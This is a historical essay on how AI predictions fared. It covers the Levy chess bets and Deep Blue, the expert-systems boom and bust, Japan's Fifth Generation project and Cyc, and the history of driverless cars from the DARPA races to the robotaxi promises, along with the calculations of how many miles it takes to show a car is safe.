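In 1968 Michie invited David Levy, a strong Scottish chess player who became an international master the following year, to a workshop in Edinburgh. Levy beat McCarthy in a friendly game, and McCarthy told him that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy, who was earning £895 a year, offered to bet £500 that none would. Michie took half of McCarthy's side of the bet (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Papert and a Californian researcher, Ed Kozdrowicki, joined later, and the stake more than doubled (Chessprogramming wiki, *David Levy*).

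In his 1974 review of Lighthill's report, McCarthy wrote that if programs did not rise above the level of an experienced amateur by 1978, he would lose £250 and be disappointed, "though not extremely surprised". He thought better searching would not be enough for master play, and that programs would also have to recognize and use what he called "chess ideas", such as how a rook and an advanced pawn work together. He admitted, "I don't see how to set a date" by which failure on this problem should disappoint the whole field, so losing the bet would not have forced him to change his view of AI.

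Lighthill gave chess more weight. His survey, in the volume by Lighthill and colleagues, recommended using the state of chess programs to judge between his own doubts about general learning systems and the "awe-inspiring" future that some of his correspondents expected. He thought chess was a fair contest between people and computers. Computers calculated far faster, but chess had so many positions that speed need not be decisive. He also expected computer manufacturers to pay for a spectacular victory to help sell their machines. In 1972, after 25 years of work, the best programs played like "county club players" in England, and masters beat them easily.

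But chess results could not easily refute Lighthill's view. He held that a program's modest success came mainly from the people who had written its evaluation function, the formula that scores a position, and that the computer added only speed and reliability. He could therefore credit even a winning program to its programmers, much as he had credited SHRDLU to the study of language.

Levy wrote in 1973 that he would win the bet, that he would still win if it ran for another ten years, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. He won the bet in 1978, when he beat the strongest program, Chess 4.7, by 3½ to 1½ at an exhibition in Toronto. He chose quiet positions that gave it little to calculate. McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid promptly, but Kozdrowicki had still not paid in February 1979. The score was more notable than the payments, because the program had drawn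 one game and won another against Levy, an international master.

Levy made a second bet, for five years, and won it against Cray Blitz in 1984. In 1989 Deep Thought beat him 4–0. He had guessed that he would be safe for ten more years and lasted eleven, although by the time he lost he had not played seriously in more than ten years.

Levy also bet on smaller questions. In 1974 he bet the makers of the program Chaos $100 that within a year they could not make a computer play the ending of rook and pawn against rook perfectly, and he won. In 1977 he made a similar bet with the Soviet programmer Vladimir Arlazarov, and about a year later he lost and owed Arlazarov a case of Scotch. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist who had discussed the ending with Levy in 1974, spent about ten years solving endgames by computing tables that held the right answer for every position. Thompson remembered Levy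 saying that computers would never play even simple endgames, while Levy recorded only the one-year bet. Either man may have misremembered, but Toffler had also turned Dreyfus's sentence into a claim of "never".

### Why searching was enough

Levy, McCarthy and Dreyfus all expected search alone to fall short, and the arithmetic seemed to support them. Papert took 30 as a plausible number of legal moves in a chess position and 7 as the number in checkers. With those figures, if each player's move counts as one turn, there are 30ⁿ possible sequences of n turns in chess and 7ⁿ in checkers. Six turns of chess give 729 million sequences, and twelve give about 530 million billion.

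Alpha-beta pruning, a method that McCarthy and several others devised in the 1950s, removes most of this work. Suppose a program has found that move A leads at worst to an even position. It then examines move B and finds that the opponent has a reply that wins the program's queen. It can drop B without examining the other replies, because this one already makes B worse than A. Unlike the heuristics that Dreyfus criticized, this method always gives the same answer as a complete search to the same depth.

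Pruning saves the most work when the program examines the best moves first. If it always does, it has to score only about 2 × 30^(n/2) final positions to search an even number of turns, n. That is about 54,000 positions for six turns and 1.5 billion for twelve. At 200 million positions a second, the complete twelve-turn search would take 84 years and the pruned one about seven seconds. Real programs do not order moves perfectly, so they take longer.

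With pruning, the work still grows exponentially, but each extra turn multiplies it by about 5.5, the square root of 30, instead of by 30. That is less than the factor of 7 for unpruned checkers. Papert had accused Dreyfus of mistaking a difference of degree between checkers and chess for a difference in kind, and these numbers support Papert. Pruning also makes faster hardware more useful. A machine a thousand times faster can look about four turns further with pruning, but only about two without it.

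Around 1980 Thompson played versions of his chess program against each other and found that each additional turn of search added roughly 200 rating points, the width of one class of American club players. Deep search can replace much of a master's judgment because a weakness that a master senses often leads to the loss of a piece several moves later, and a program that looks far enough ahead finds that loss. Chess 4.7's programmers had acted on this idea in 1973, when they made their program search every move instead of only the plausible ones.

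Dreyfus had noticed an early sign of this. In a footnote to his 1965 report, he observed that programs without heuristics did at least as well as programs with them wherever anyone had compared the two, including in chess. He rightly took this as evidence against Newell and Simon's theory of human thought, but it also hinted at how a computer would win at chess.

### Deep Blue

In February 1996 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue beat him 3½–2½ in New York. The machine examined about 200 million positions a second, usually looked about twelve turns ahead, and followed forcing lines much further. Grandmasters had helped tune its evaluation function. The match was not for the title, but a computer had beaten the champion 30 years after Simon's deadline. IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine, which fits Lighthill's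 guess about why a manufacturer would want such a victory.

Dreyfus debated the result with the philosopher Daniel Dennett and argued that it showed little about intelligence in general. The rules of chess settle in advance which facts matter, whereas in everyday life much of the difficulty is working out what is relevant. Dreyfus had drawn the same distinction in 1965, using the example of a horse race. A bettor can study a horse's age, jockey and past results, but the horse may also be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarreled with the owner, and nobody can list every such possibility. Dreyfus had therefore argued beforehand that success in a formal game would not carry over to ordinary life, though he had not expected a computer to succeed at chess.

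McCarthy was unhappy for a different reason. He liked a Soviet colleague's remark that chess was the *Drosophila* of AI, meaning that it could be a simple case for studying general laws, as the fruit fly had been for genetics. In a 1997 *Science* article, he complained that chess research had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. They would have learned a little science, but mainly produced "very fast fruit flies". He thought competition and publicity had displaced the study of how to play well with little calculation, and he took the vast number of positions Deep Blue examined as a measure of how poorly researchers understood intelligence.

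Some of this was an old complaint. In 1974 McCarthy had objected that SIGART printed the scores of computer tournaments as if the programs were human players, without explaining why a program had missed the right move. But he had also believed that master-level play would need chess ideas, and Deep Blue proved him wrong.

DeepMind's AlphaZero later did more to support Dreyfus's interest in economical play. In 2017 it beat a leading conventional program while examining only about a thousandth as many positions. It had learned chess by playing against itself, and it used a neural network to pick out the moves worth examining, which is close to what Dreyfus meant by zeroing in. This supports his description of good players, but because AlphaZero ran on digital computers, it also contradicts his view of what such computers could do.

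### Whether contemporaries should have believed Dreyfus

Histories of AI differ on the merits of Dreyfus's 1965 report. Muehlhauser expected little from a critique of AI by a philosopher whose dissertation was on Martin Heidegger. After reading it, he judged its criticisms of 1960s AI "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He also found that AI researchers had hardly answered them, and had often misrepresented them when they did.

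Muehlhauser then tried to work out what he would have believed at the time. He thought he might well have shared the hopes of optimists such as Simon and Minsky if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours and spent most of that time talking to them. After more than 40 hours, he would probably have come to doubt those hopes. He cautioned that he could not read the report without knowing what had happened since, and that in 1965 he might have deferred to the experts or ignored a philosopher's views on computing. Some skeptics of the period also deserved little attention. The librarian Mortimer Taube, for example, argued in 1961 that a theorem of mathematical logic ruled out intelligent machines, but he never explained why it did not rule out intelligent brains.

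Some of Dreyfus's careful contemporaries had doubts of their own. At a panel discussion in 1961, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that translation and pattern recognition might require a new type of computer, one in which no single component had an easily described job. This description fits neural networks, though engineers now run them on digital machines. At the same event, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied that these were nice bets, "but how long do we have to wait?"

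Muehlhauser excuses Dreyfus for saying "digital computer" on the grounds that he meant one programmed by the methods of the 1960s. This reading is generous, because Dreyfus proposed non-digital machines as the long-term alternative. His contemporaries had good reason to share his doubts about Simon's timetable and about whether hand-written rules would produce intelligence. But they had much less reason to accept his claim of a limit on digital computers as such, which first proved wrong in chess.

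### Tests, changes of mind and predictions

The optimists named the clearest tests. Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and McCarthy and Michie bet money that one would beat Levy by 1978. Levy was the only skeptic who accepted equally definite terms. Dreyfus never said what standard of play would count as a significant development, so Papert could fairly ask whether Mac Hack had already met it.

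Simon's deadline passed without any discussion at the field's meetings, according to Dreyfus, who took some pleasure in pointing this out. McCarthy paid his debt, but he had already said that losing would not greatly surprise him. Levy changed his mind most visibly. He had bet on ten years in 1968 but made his next bet for only five, and then he offered a prize to the first team whose program beat him. In 1986, thirteen years after consigning an electronic champion to science fiction, he published an article with the title *When will Brute Force Programs beat Kasparov?*

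Dreyfus's explanation implied that success in a formal game would not bring general intelligence, and Deep Blue could only play chess. It also implied that programs would stay near their 1972 level, but they improved well beyond it. Simon was right that a computer could beat the champion but wrong about the date and the method, since he expected programs to win by choosing moves selectively, as people do. Lighthill's proposed test came out in the optimists' favor in 1997, but the century ended without a general learning system, as he had forecast.

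## Expert systems and the funding collapse of the late 1980s

Chess programs improved by searching more, but from the late 1960s many AI researchers tried instead to give programs more knowledge. Their model was Dendral, the chemistry program that Lighthill had admired. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had studied under Simon, helped create it. He concluded that a program needs a specialist's knowledge more than a powerful general method of reasoning. He and his students wrote more programs of this kind, known as expert systems, and in the 1980s governments and companies spent heavily on them. By the early 1990s most backers had lost interest.

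### How an expert system reasons

Mycin, a Stanford program of the 1970s, helped doctors choose antibiotics. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, quotes one of its rules, which concerns meningitis in patients with burns. Rule 2 below is a shortened version of it, and the other two are simplified examples that show how rules link up:

1. If the patient has a fever, a stiff neck and abnormal spinal fluid, then the infection may be bacterial meningitis.
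2. If the infection may be bacterial meningitis, no organisms showed up in the stained sample, and the patient has serious burns, then the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* may be a cause.
3. If *Pseudomonas* may be a cause, then the treatment should include a drug that kills it.

A separate piece of software, the inference engine, applies the rules. In forward chaining, it starts from the known facts and applies every rule whose conditions they meet. In backward chaining, it starts from the question. To choose a drug, it looks for rules that end in a drug and finds rule 3, so it has to check whether *Pseudomonas* is likely. It works back through rule 2 to rule 1, prompting the doctor only for the facts those rules mention. It can then print the chain of rules as an explanation, which mattered because users distrusted systems that gave answers without reasons.

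Mycin's inference engine contained no medical knowledge, so Feigenbaum's group could remove the medical rules and offer the remaining program, Emycin, as a "shell" for other subjects. Specialists called knowledge engineers filled such shells by interviewing an expert, writing rules, running test cases, tracing each mistake to the rules behind it and going back to the expert.

Updating the rules takes more work as the system grows, because rules affect one another. Suppose a hospital adopts a better stain that reveals bacteria the old one missed. A sample with no visible organisms now means something different, and somebody has to check every rule that refers to such a sample. A system with 480 rules has about 115,000 pairs of rules that might conflict, and a system ten times larger has about 11.5 million. Most pairs never interact, but the engineers have to find the ones that do.

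The cost of maintaining expert systems is clearest at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer. Its expert system XCON, which began with 480 rules, worked out which parts each customer's order required. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year with XCON and a related system, but that by 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even if each had cost $200,000 a year, the total would have been under $12 million, so DEC probably still saved far more than it spent on maintenance. Few other companies had a task worth that much, and AI specialists' wages had risen because of a shortage.

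Adding rules did not help expert systems with cases outside their subject. Mycin's rules covered only infections, so a doctor who entered the symptoms of a poisoned patient could still get advice about bacteria. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, calls this weakness brittleness. He adds that the systems could not learn, and that even a good diagnostic program saved doctors little time because diagnosis is a small part of their job.

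### Japan's project and the replies to it

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers for processing knowledge. The computers, in effect inference engines, would use many processors at once and run on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for what follows from them. A new research institute, ICOT, ran the project with young engineers on loan from Japanese computer companies. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) gives its funding as $500 million, while *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the investment as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

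Feigenbaum praised the plan as an invited speaker in Tokyo in 1981, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, he and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan could become the world's dominant industrial power and that the United States needed a large project of its own. Feigenbaum had co-founded companies that sold expert systems, so he stood to gain from such a project. Garvey points out that the Japanese plan included no commercial products.

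McCarthy's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) was more careful than the book. He wrote that building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would almost certainly succeed. But he doubted the larger goals, because common-sense reasoning needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one".

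The United States responded in 1983, when DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had funded Harpy, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year program costing about a billion dollars. DARPA promised Congress direct military uses, including self-driving vehicles. According to Haigh, the plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers became faster. Thirteen companies also formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Britain, which had cut AI funding after Lighthill's report, spent about $500 million on its Alvey program, and the European ESPRIT program received $1.5 billion over five years. Much of this money went to computing in general.

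Japan delivered about what McCarthy had expected. Tech Monitor reported that the final stage was meant to produce a machine with 1,000 processors that would run 500 times faster than the best conventional mainframes and interpret human speech. ICOT built machines with 512 and 256 processors. Its theorem-proving program ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one, which is 86 per cent of the greatest possible gain and a good result in parallel computing. But ICOT's summary of its achievements includes no machine that understood speech. In June 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone. By then the computer industry had moved in another direction, according to a *New York Times* story reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

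DARPA's speech recognition work went well, but at the end of 1987 the agency abandoned its main self-driving vehicle. It then shifted its computing money from logical reasoning to fast numerical calculation. Federal budget cuts contributed to the shift, so it doesn't reflect only disappointment with AI.

### The market

AI companies expected businesses to buy expert systems and the special computers that ran them. Most AI programmers used Lisp, a language that labels every piece of data with its type, and ordinary processors handled those labels slowly. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., both spinoffs of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp. Their speed advantage could not last long. If a special machine is eight times faster than an ordinary one, and ordinary machines double in speed every 18 months, they catch up in four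 and a half years unless the special machine improves too. Sun and Apollo, which sold general-purpose workstations to far more customers, soon offered faster machines at much lower prices.

Most of the leading software firms sold shells, and customers found they lacked the skills to fill them with knowledge. Lisp programs also connected poorly to the databases where companies kept their records. Phillips concludes that companies used very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s. Carnegie Group, which the designer of XCON co-founded, had not made a profit by 1989 and got most of its revenue from custom work for large partners.

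In 1986 analysts predicted that the whole AI market would be worth between $2 billion and $12 billion by 1990. Actual revenue was about $400 million, so the forecasts were 5 to 30 times too high. Phillips warns that even reputable magazines gave very different figures for the same year, but no plausible counting error would explain so large a gap.

### A warning from inside the field

In August 1984, while the boom was still growing, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on whether it would end badly. Drew McDermott of Yale described the danger in his introduction, and Roger Schank, also of Yale, made the strongest case for taking it seriously. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the published transcript, shows that Marvin Minsky was not on the panel, although popular histories often say that he and Schank gave the warning there.

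Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine that within five years Strategic Computing collapsed because its vehicles failed. Japan also gave up, every startup failed, and large companies lost interest. Researchers renamed their projects because nobody would fund AI. Some people already called this scenario the "AI Winter", a phrase modeled on nuclear winter. McDermott said, "I don't think this scenario is very likely to happen", but he raised it to urge researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public.

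Schank explained how AI could lose its research funding. Large companies were staffing new AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. These groups would produce less than their managers expected, and the companies' presidents would complain to senior defense officials, who could cut the funding. He cared little about what newspapers promised, but he wanted companies to say what they expected and by when. He also admitted that a colleague had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. He had thought he could do the work in ten years, and now thought fifty might not be enough.

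Two panelists disagreed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures and a shakeout among companies, but thought government funding would hold steady or grow. Asked whether AI might suffer another cut like the one that ended the 1970s speech program, he put the chances at "nil". John McDermott, the designer of XCON, argued that customers who expected too much would simply become better informed. A fifth speaker, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University, predicted a mild "AI dusk" and said it might do the field good.

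By the end of the 1980s, Drew McDermott's scenario had largely come true. DARPA had abandoned its vehicle project, investors had stopped funding startups, and company teams were dropping the name AI, which one businessman in the 1984 audience had said his group was already trying to do. But Japan's government stayed in computing and started another program, and the four best-known expert system firms all survived in some form into the late 1990s, so Haigh goes slightly too far when he writes that the collapse happened just as McDermott described.

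Haigh doubts that the 1970s had an AI winter, but he considers this one real. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, he reports that grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and young researchers most, and that attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, between 1995 and 2010. But he found no sign that universities dropped AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. In 1991 the two main American computing societies included AI among ten subjects that every computer science student should cover. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose during the same years.

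The slump helped some research, because the loss of faith in rules made room for other methods. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, published a book in 1988 on networks that represent uncertain beliefs and revise them by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. By the mid-1990s, probability was central to the standard AI textbook. An IBM group had meanwhile been building speech recognizers from word statistics instead of grammatical rules. IBM did not call this work AI, so anyone who judged progress only by work labeled AI would have missed it.

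### How each side explained it

Defenders often said that the technology had succeeded under other names. People in the industry told Phillips that once a program worked, nobody called it AI any more, and she took her title from that remark. There is good evidence for this view. In the 1990s companies sold much the same rule-based software as "business logic", Oracle built rules into its databases, and network security came to rely on them. Feigenbaum reported in 1994 on expert systems in Japan and, according to Stanford University News Service, said that companies there "just do it without endless analysis and discussion." But this evidence shows only that rules were useful. In 1983 Feigenbaum and McCorduck had predicted that knowledge engineering would dominate computing by the 1990s, and it did not.

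Others blamed how expert-system companies were run. Phillips faults professors who had never run companies, sales talks about technology instead of customers' problems, and a late move to personal computers. These mistakes were real, but Haigh's comparison with relational databases suggests they were not decisive. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, also came from research laboratories and reached the market through startups close to universities, yet they became standard in business and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. Maintenance was probably the more important difference, because a customer's ordinary programmers could maintain a database, while an expert system needed new experts to look after it.

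The Fifth Generation's defenders made their case at an evaluation workshop its organizers held in 1992. In their *Preface* to the proceedings, Shunichi Uchida and Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's director, wrote that they had solved most of the technical problems and completed the prototype. Philip Treleaven, a British adviser who had worked briefly at ICOT, credited the project with improving Japanese software and changing how Europe organized its research. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, he called the plan a "Road Map" that was still relevant. Both judgments are unsurprising, since the organizers had invited foreign researchers who had worked with them.

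Ehud Shapiro, who had believed in logic programming from the start, judged in his *Report* (1992) to the workshop that the project had fully achieved its aims of building an innovative system and raising Japan's prestige. But he admitted that he and other believers had hoped to see the superiority of logic programming "demonstrated beyond doubt", and that this had not happened. He blamed this on the short time left for applications and on ICOT having developed them itself, without users who needed them. He therefore proposed giving the software to people with real problems to solve. The proposal was a fair test of his excuse, and logic programming remained a specialist tool.

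Fuchi could fairly say that some critics were judging the project by the wrong standard, since he had told Creative Computing (1984) that it was not meant to bring short-term benefits. By 1992, though, he was acknowledging that people criticized it because "we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

The critics thought the approach itself was wrong. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, pointed out in 1983 that Simon and Newell had claimed a quarter of a century earlier that machines were close to what Japan was now promising. This was a reason to distrust Japan's forecast. *Mind over Machine*, a 1986 book by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, offered an explanation of why it would fail. The brothers argued that beginners follow rules and experts go beyond them, so a computer that only follows rules stays at a beginner's stage. They thought it unfair to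 blame managers for failing to sell a product that did not work as promised.

Their theory fits the trouble that knowledge engineers had getting experts to state their rules. It fits less well with Mycin, which chose antibiotics about as accurately as a physician, and Prospector, which evaluated mineral sites almost as well as geological consultants. Rules could match experts on narrow questions but failed when the question changed, a pattern closer to Hubert Dreyfus's older argument that nobody can list in advance everything that might matter.

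### Cyc and the missing knowledge

Some defenders argued that the programs were brittle because they did not yet contain enough knowledge. Douglas Lenat, a former Stanford and Carnegie Mellon researcher, set out to give a computer the everyday knowledge that experts never think to mention, such as the fact that a mother is older than her child. He called the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia". He estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge by hand would take about 2,000 person-years. He thought Cyc would then have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers.

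This forecast gave an amount of work instead of a date. Haigh writes that from 1983 Lenat received 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. A team of that size would have done 2,000 person-years of work in five years, so either the estimate was badly wrong or, more likely, Haigh's figures are for the whole consortium. When MCC began to break up in 1994, a private company took over Cyc and kept adding to it. Cyc now holds about 30 million rules, more than 60,000 times as many as the first version of XCON, but it has never become the independent reader that Lenat described.

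Lenat could always answer that Cyc needed more knowledge, because he and his critics never agreed on a test. In a simple test, outsiders could have given Cyc an unfamiliar newspaper every year, asked it questions about the contents, and compared its scores with its number of rules. Flat scores as the rules multiplied would have counted against Lenat's thesis, and a sudden rise would have supported it.

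Judgments of Cyc since Lenat's death in 2023 differ. In 2024 Haigh wrote that the grand vision had failed, partly because nobody could build a single consistent store of knowledge. For example, a store that covers both biology and novels must record that vampires do not exist and that Dracula is a vampire. If that was the obstacle, adding facts would have made it worse. Senator is kinder, ranking Cyc as perhaps the most significant effort of its time to write knowledge down formally. He is judging it as research, while Haigh is judging whether it did what Lenat said it would.

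Language models provide the clearest evidence against Lenat's forecast. They learn a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without starting from a hand-built store, so the long stage of manual entry was not necessary. Today's neurosymbolic systems still reflect his wish for knowledge that people can inspect and check.

### The three questions in the 1980s

Market analysts made the clearest prediction, giving a sum of money and a year, and they were wrong. The Fifth Generation project set targets for its machines' speed and speech handling, but McCarthy complained in 1983 that the level of intelligence it aimed for was "ill-defined". He also correctly predicted which part of the project would succeed and which probably would not. Drew McDermott listed visible signs of a collapse and set a five-year time frame for them, but he called a collapse unlikely, so when it happened it should have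 changed his mind more than Schank's.

Institutions changed their plans more readily than individuals did. DARPA moved its money, Japan started a different program, and many software firms rewrote their products in ordinary programming languages. When Haigh wrote in 2024, Feigenbaum still held that a few hundred well-chosen rules can equal a professional's judgment, while Lenat had kept adding millions of rules. Both defended knowledge-based systems, but they could not both be right about why so many had disappointed. Garvey found that many American computer scientists later claimed they had always thought Japan's Fifth Generation an empty threat, though they judged the American and European programs less harshly.

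If expert systems had merely lost their name, as some claimed, rules should have survived inside ordinary software, and they did. Lenat's explanation implied that a machine with enough facts could teach itself, which did not happen. The Dreyfus brothers were right that hand-written rules would not lead to general intelligence, but they concluded that no machine could ever reproduce it. In 1986, the year their book appeared, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on training neural networks with several layers to learn from examples. Few people on either side of the expert systems debate were following that work. A leading AI textbook of 1983 had dismissed this kind of learning in two sentences.

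## Driverless cars, from a failed desert race to city taxis

DARPA abandoned its main self-driving vehicle in 1987, but Congress later set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. To find better ideas, the agency organized the Grand Challenge, a race with a $1 million prize for the fastest vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours with nobody aboard and no remote control. On March 13, 2004, 15 vehicles started and none finished.

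Sandstorm, a converted Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University, went furthest in the first DARPA Grand Challenge, at 7.4 miles. It then misjudged a hairpin bend by six inches and got stuck with its outer tires over the edge of the road, according to Carnegie Mellon's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come*. The university thought its team had moved the technology "light years ahead" in a year. The U.S. Department of Defense told Congress that many people considered the race a success because of the interest it had created. Entrants and organizers had reasons to call it a success, and a robot that had covered 5 per cent of the course was weak evidence for that view. DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again 19 months later.

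### How the second race went better

On October 8, 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, according to DARPA. Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, averaging 19 miles an hour. Sandstorm came second, about 11 minutes behind.

For the 2004 race, Carnegie Mellon mapped about 50,000 square miles of desert, and software and human experts planned Sandstorm's path in detail before the start. Scientific American reported that no other robot carried such careful instructions. But an advance plan cannot correct a six-inch steering error or reveal a rock on the road. For 2005 the teams worked on what their vehicles could perceive for themselves, as Stanley's software shows.

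Lasers on Stanley's roof measured the height of the ground up to about 25 yards ahead, and the software marked an obstacle wherever the heights of nearby points differed too much. When the car pitched over a bump, small errors in its estimated tilt made flat ground look like a step, so an early version flagged about one patch of safe road in eight. The team had a person drive the car over safe ground, and a program adjusted the thresholds to match where the person had driven. False alarms fell to well under one in a thousand.

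A car whose lasers reach only 25 yards ahead has to drive slowly. So Stanley's camera recorded the color of the ground that the lasers had just shown to be safe, and the software looked for similar ground further off, relearning the colors as the light and the surface changed. If the road was clear well ahead, the car sped up. It slowed down after hard jolts, following a rule the team had fitted to a human driver's behavior on rough roads. Much of this behavior was learned from examples.

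The teams also tested for longer. In July 2005 Sandstorm drove 200 miles around a racetrack in seven hours without help. A racetrack is easier than a desert, but a run that long exposes faults that take hours to appear.

The optimistic reading of 2004 proved right, although Carnegie Mellon and the Pentagon had little basis for it. But the armed forces never came near their goal for 2015. In 2007, six vehicles finished a third DARPA race, through a mock town with traffic. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and started a driverless car project in 2009, which later became Waymo.

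### The promises of 2015 to 2020

Carmakers and technology companies then began to promise driverless cars by particular dates. They were selling cars with what engineers call level 2 automation, in which the car steers and brakes but a person must watch the road. They were promising level 4 or higher. A level 4 car does all the driving within set areas and conditions, with no human supervision.

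| Promise | Due | On the road at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017 | Driver assistance that needed an attentive driver |
| Musk, October 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such trip |
| General Motors, November 2017: driverless taxis in dense cities | 2019 | Test cars with safety drivers |
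| Musk, April 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None |
| BMW, July 2016: fully automated cars in production | 2021 | Driver assistance |
| Ford, August 2016: a taxi with no steering wheel, in large numbers | 2021 | A few test taxis with safety drivers |
| Waymo, March 2018: enough cars for up to a million trips a day | 2022 | Driverless taxis in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco, making far fewer trips |

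Waymo came closest. It opened a paid taxi service near Phoenix in December 2018, as planned, but kept a person behind the wheel on nearly every trip. It opened fully driverless rides to the public there in October 2020.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, keeps a chart of 20 such forecasts that executives had made by 2017. According to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true, either on time or late. He judges strictly, and someone more lenient might count Waymo's taxis as a late success for a few of them.

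### A death, a closure and a suspension

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software labeled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not programmed the system to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and it had disabled the car's factory emergency braking. The person hired to take over in an emergency was watching a show on a phone.

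Uber's cars had driven two or three million miles by then. Someone dies on American roads about once every 90 million miles driven, so ordinary drivers would have had about a 3 per cent chance of a death over that distance. The crash was therefore strong evidence that Uber's system was much worse than a human driver, but weak evidence about other companies' systems. Uber sold its driverless car unit in 2020.

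Argo AI closed in October 2022 without any comparable accident. Ford had invested in it to build the car promised for 2021, and Volkswagen later joined. Ford revised its forecast more openly, and at greater expense, than most optimists in this history. It took a $2.7 billion loss on the company, said that profitable driverless cars in large numbers were a long way off, and shifted to driver assistance that it could sell sooner.

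Cruise, which General Motors owned, was the first to run a regular driverless service in the center of a major city, San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later, partly because officials believed Cruise had held back video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

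Skeptics felt vindicated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), which quoted Brooks's warning that "yet another AI winter" might come soon. No winter followed, California's order applied only to Cruise, and Waymo kept carrying passengers in the same city.

### Why the last failures take longest

Driverless cars learn to handle ordinary driving first because they encounter it constantly. The remaining failures come from thousands of unusual situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, a mattress on the road or a load sticking out of a parked truck. Engineers call these situations the long tail. Each may occur once every million miles or less often, so a successful demonstration on a 20-mile route provides almost no evidence of how a car will handle them.

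The long tail of rare failures takes more driving to study as the car improves. If a car fails once in 1,000 miles, engineers can collect 100 failures in 100,000 miles of driving. If it fails once in 100,000 miles, they need ten million miles to collect as many. A project that got 99 per cent of the way in two years may therefore still have most of its work ahead. Simulated driving helps, but a simulator can only include situations that somebody has recorded or imagined.

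Proving that a car is safe is just as slow. Suppose a car has a probability F of a death in any given mile. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe as people, we need n to be large enough that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting that far. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, solved this for any level of confidence C:

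n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − F)

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) put the American rate in 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. With C at 0.95 and F at 0.000000011, the formula gives about 272 million miles without a death. Dividing three by the death rate gives a quick approximation.

If one death occurs during testing, the company would need about 430 million miles. To show that a car is ten times as safe as human drivers, it would need about 2.7 billion miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a death rate close to that of human drivers to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, because the car would have to be involved in about 96 deaths. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 400 years to cover that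 distance. They concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car's safety before its release. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to compare injury rates.

### Brooks keeps score

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published his own dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, explained that he had seen "an immense amount of hype" about driverless cars, AI and space travel. He has kept the original wording and dates and added comments beside them, so readers can compare his predictions with what happened and with how he judged them.

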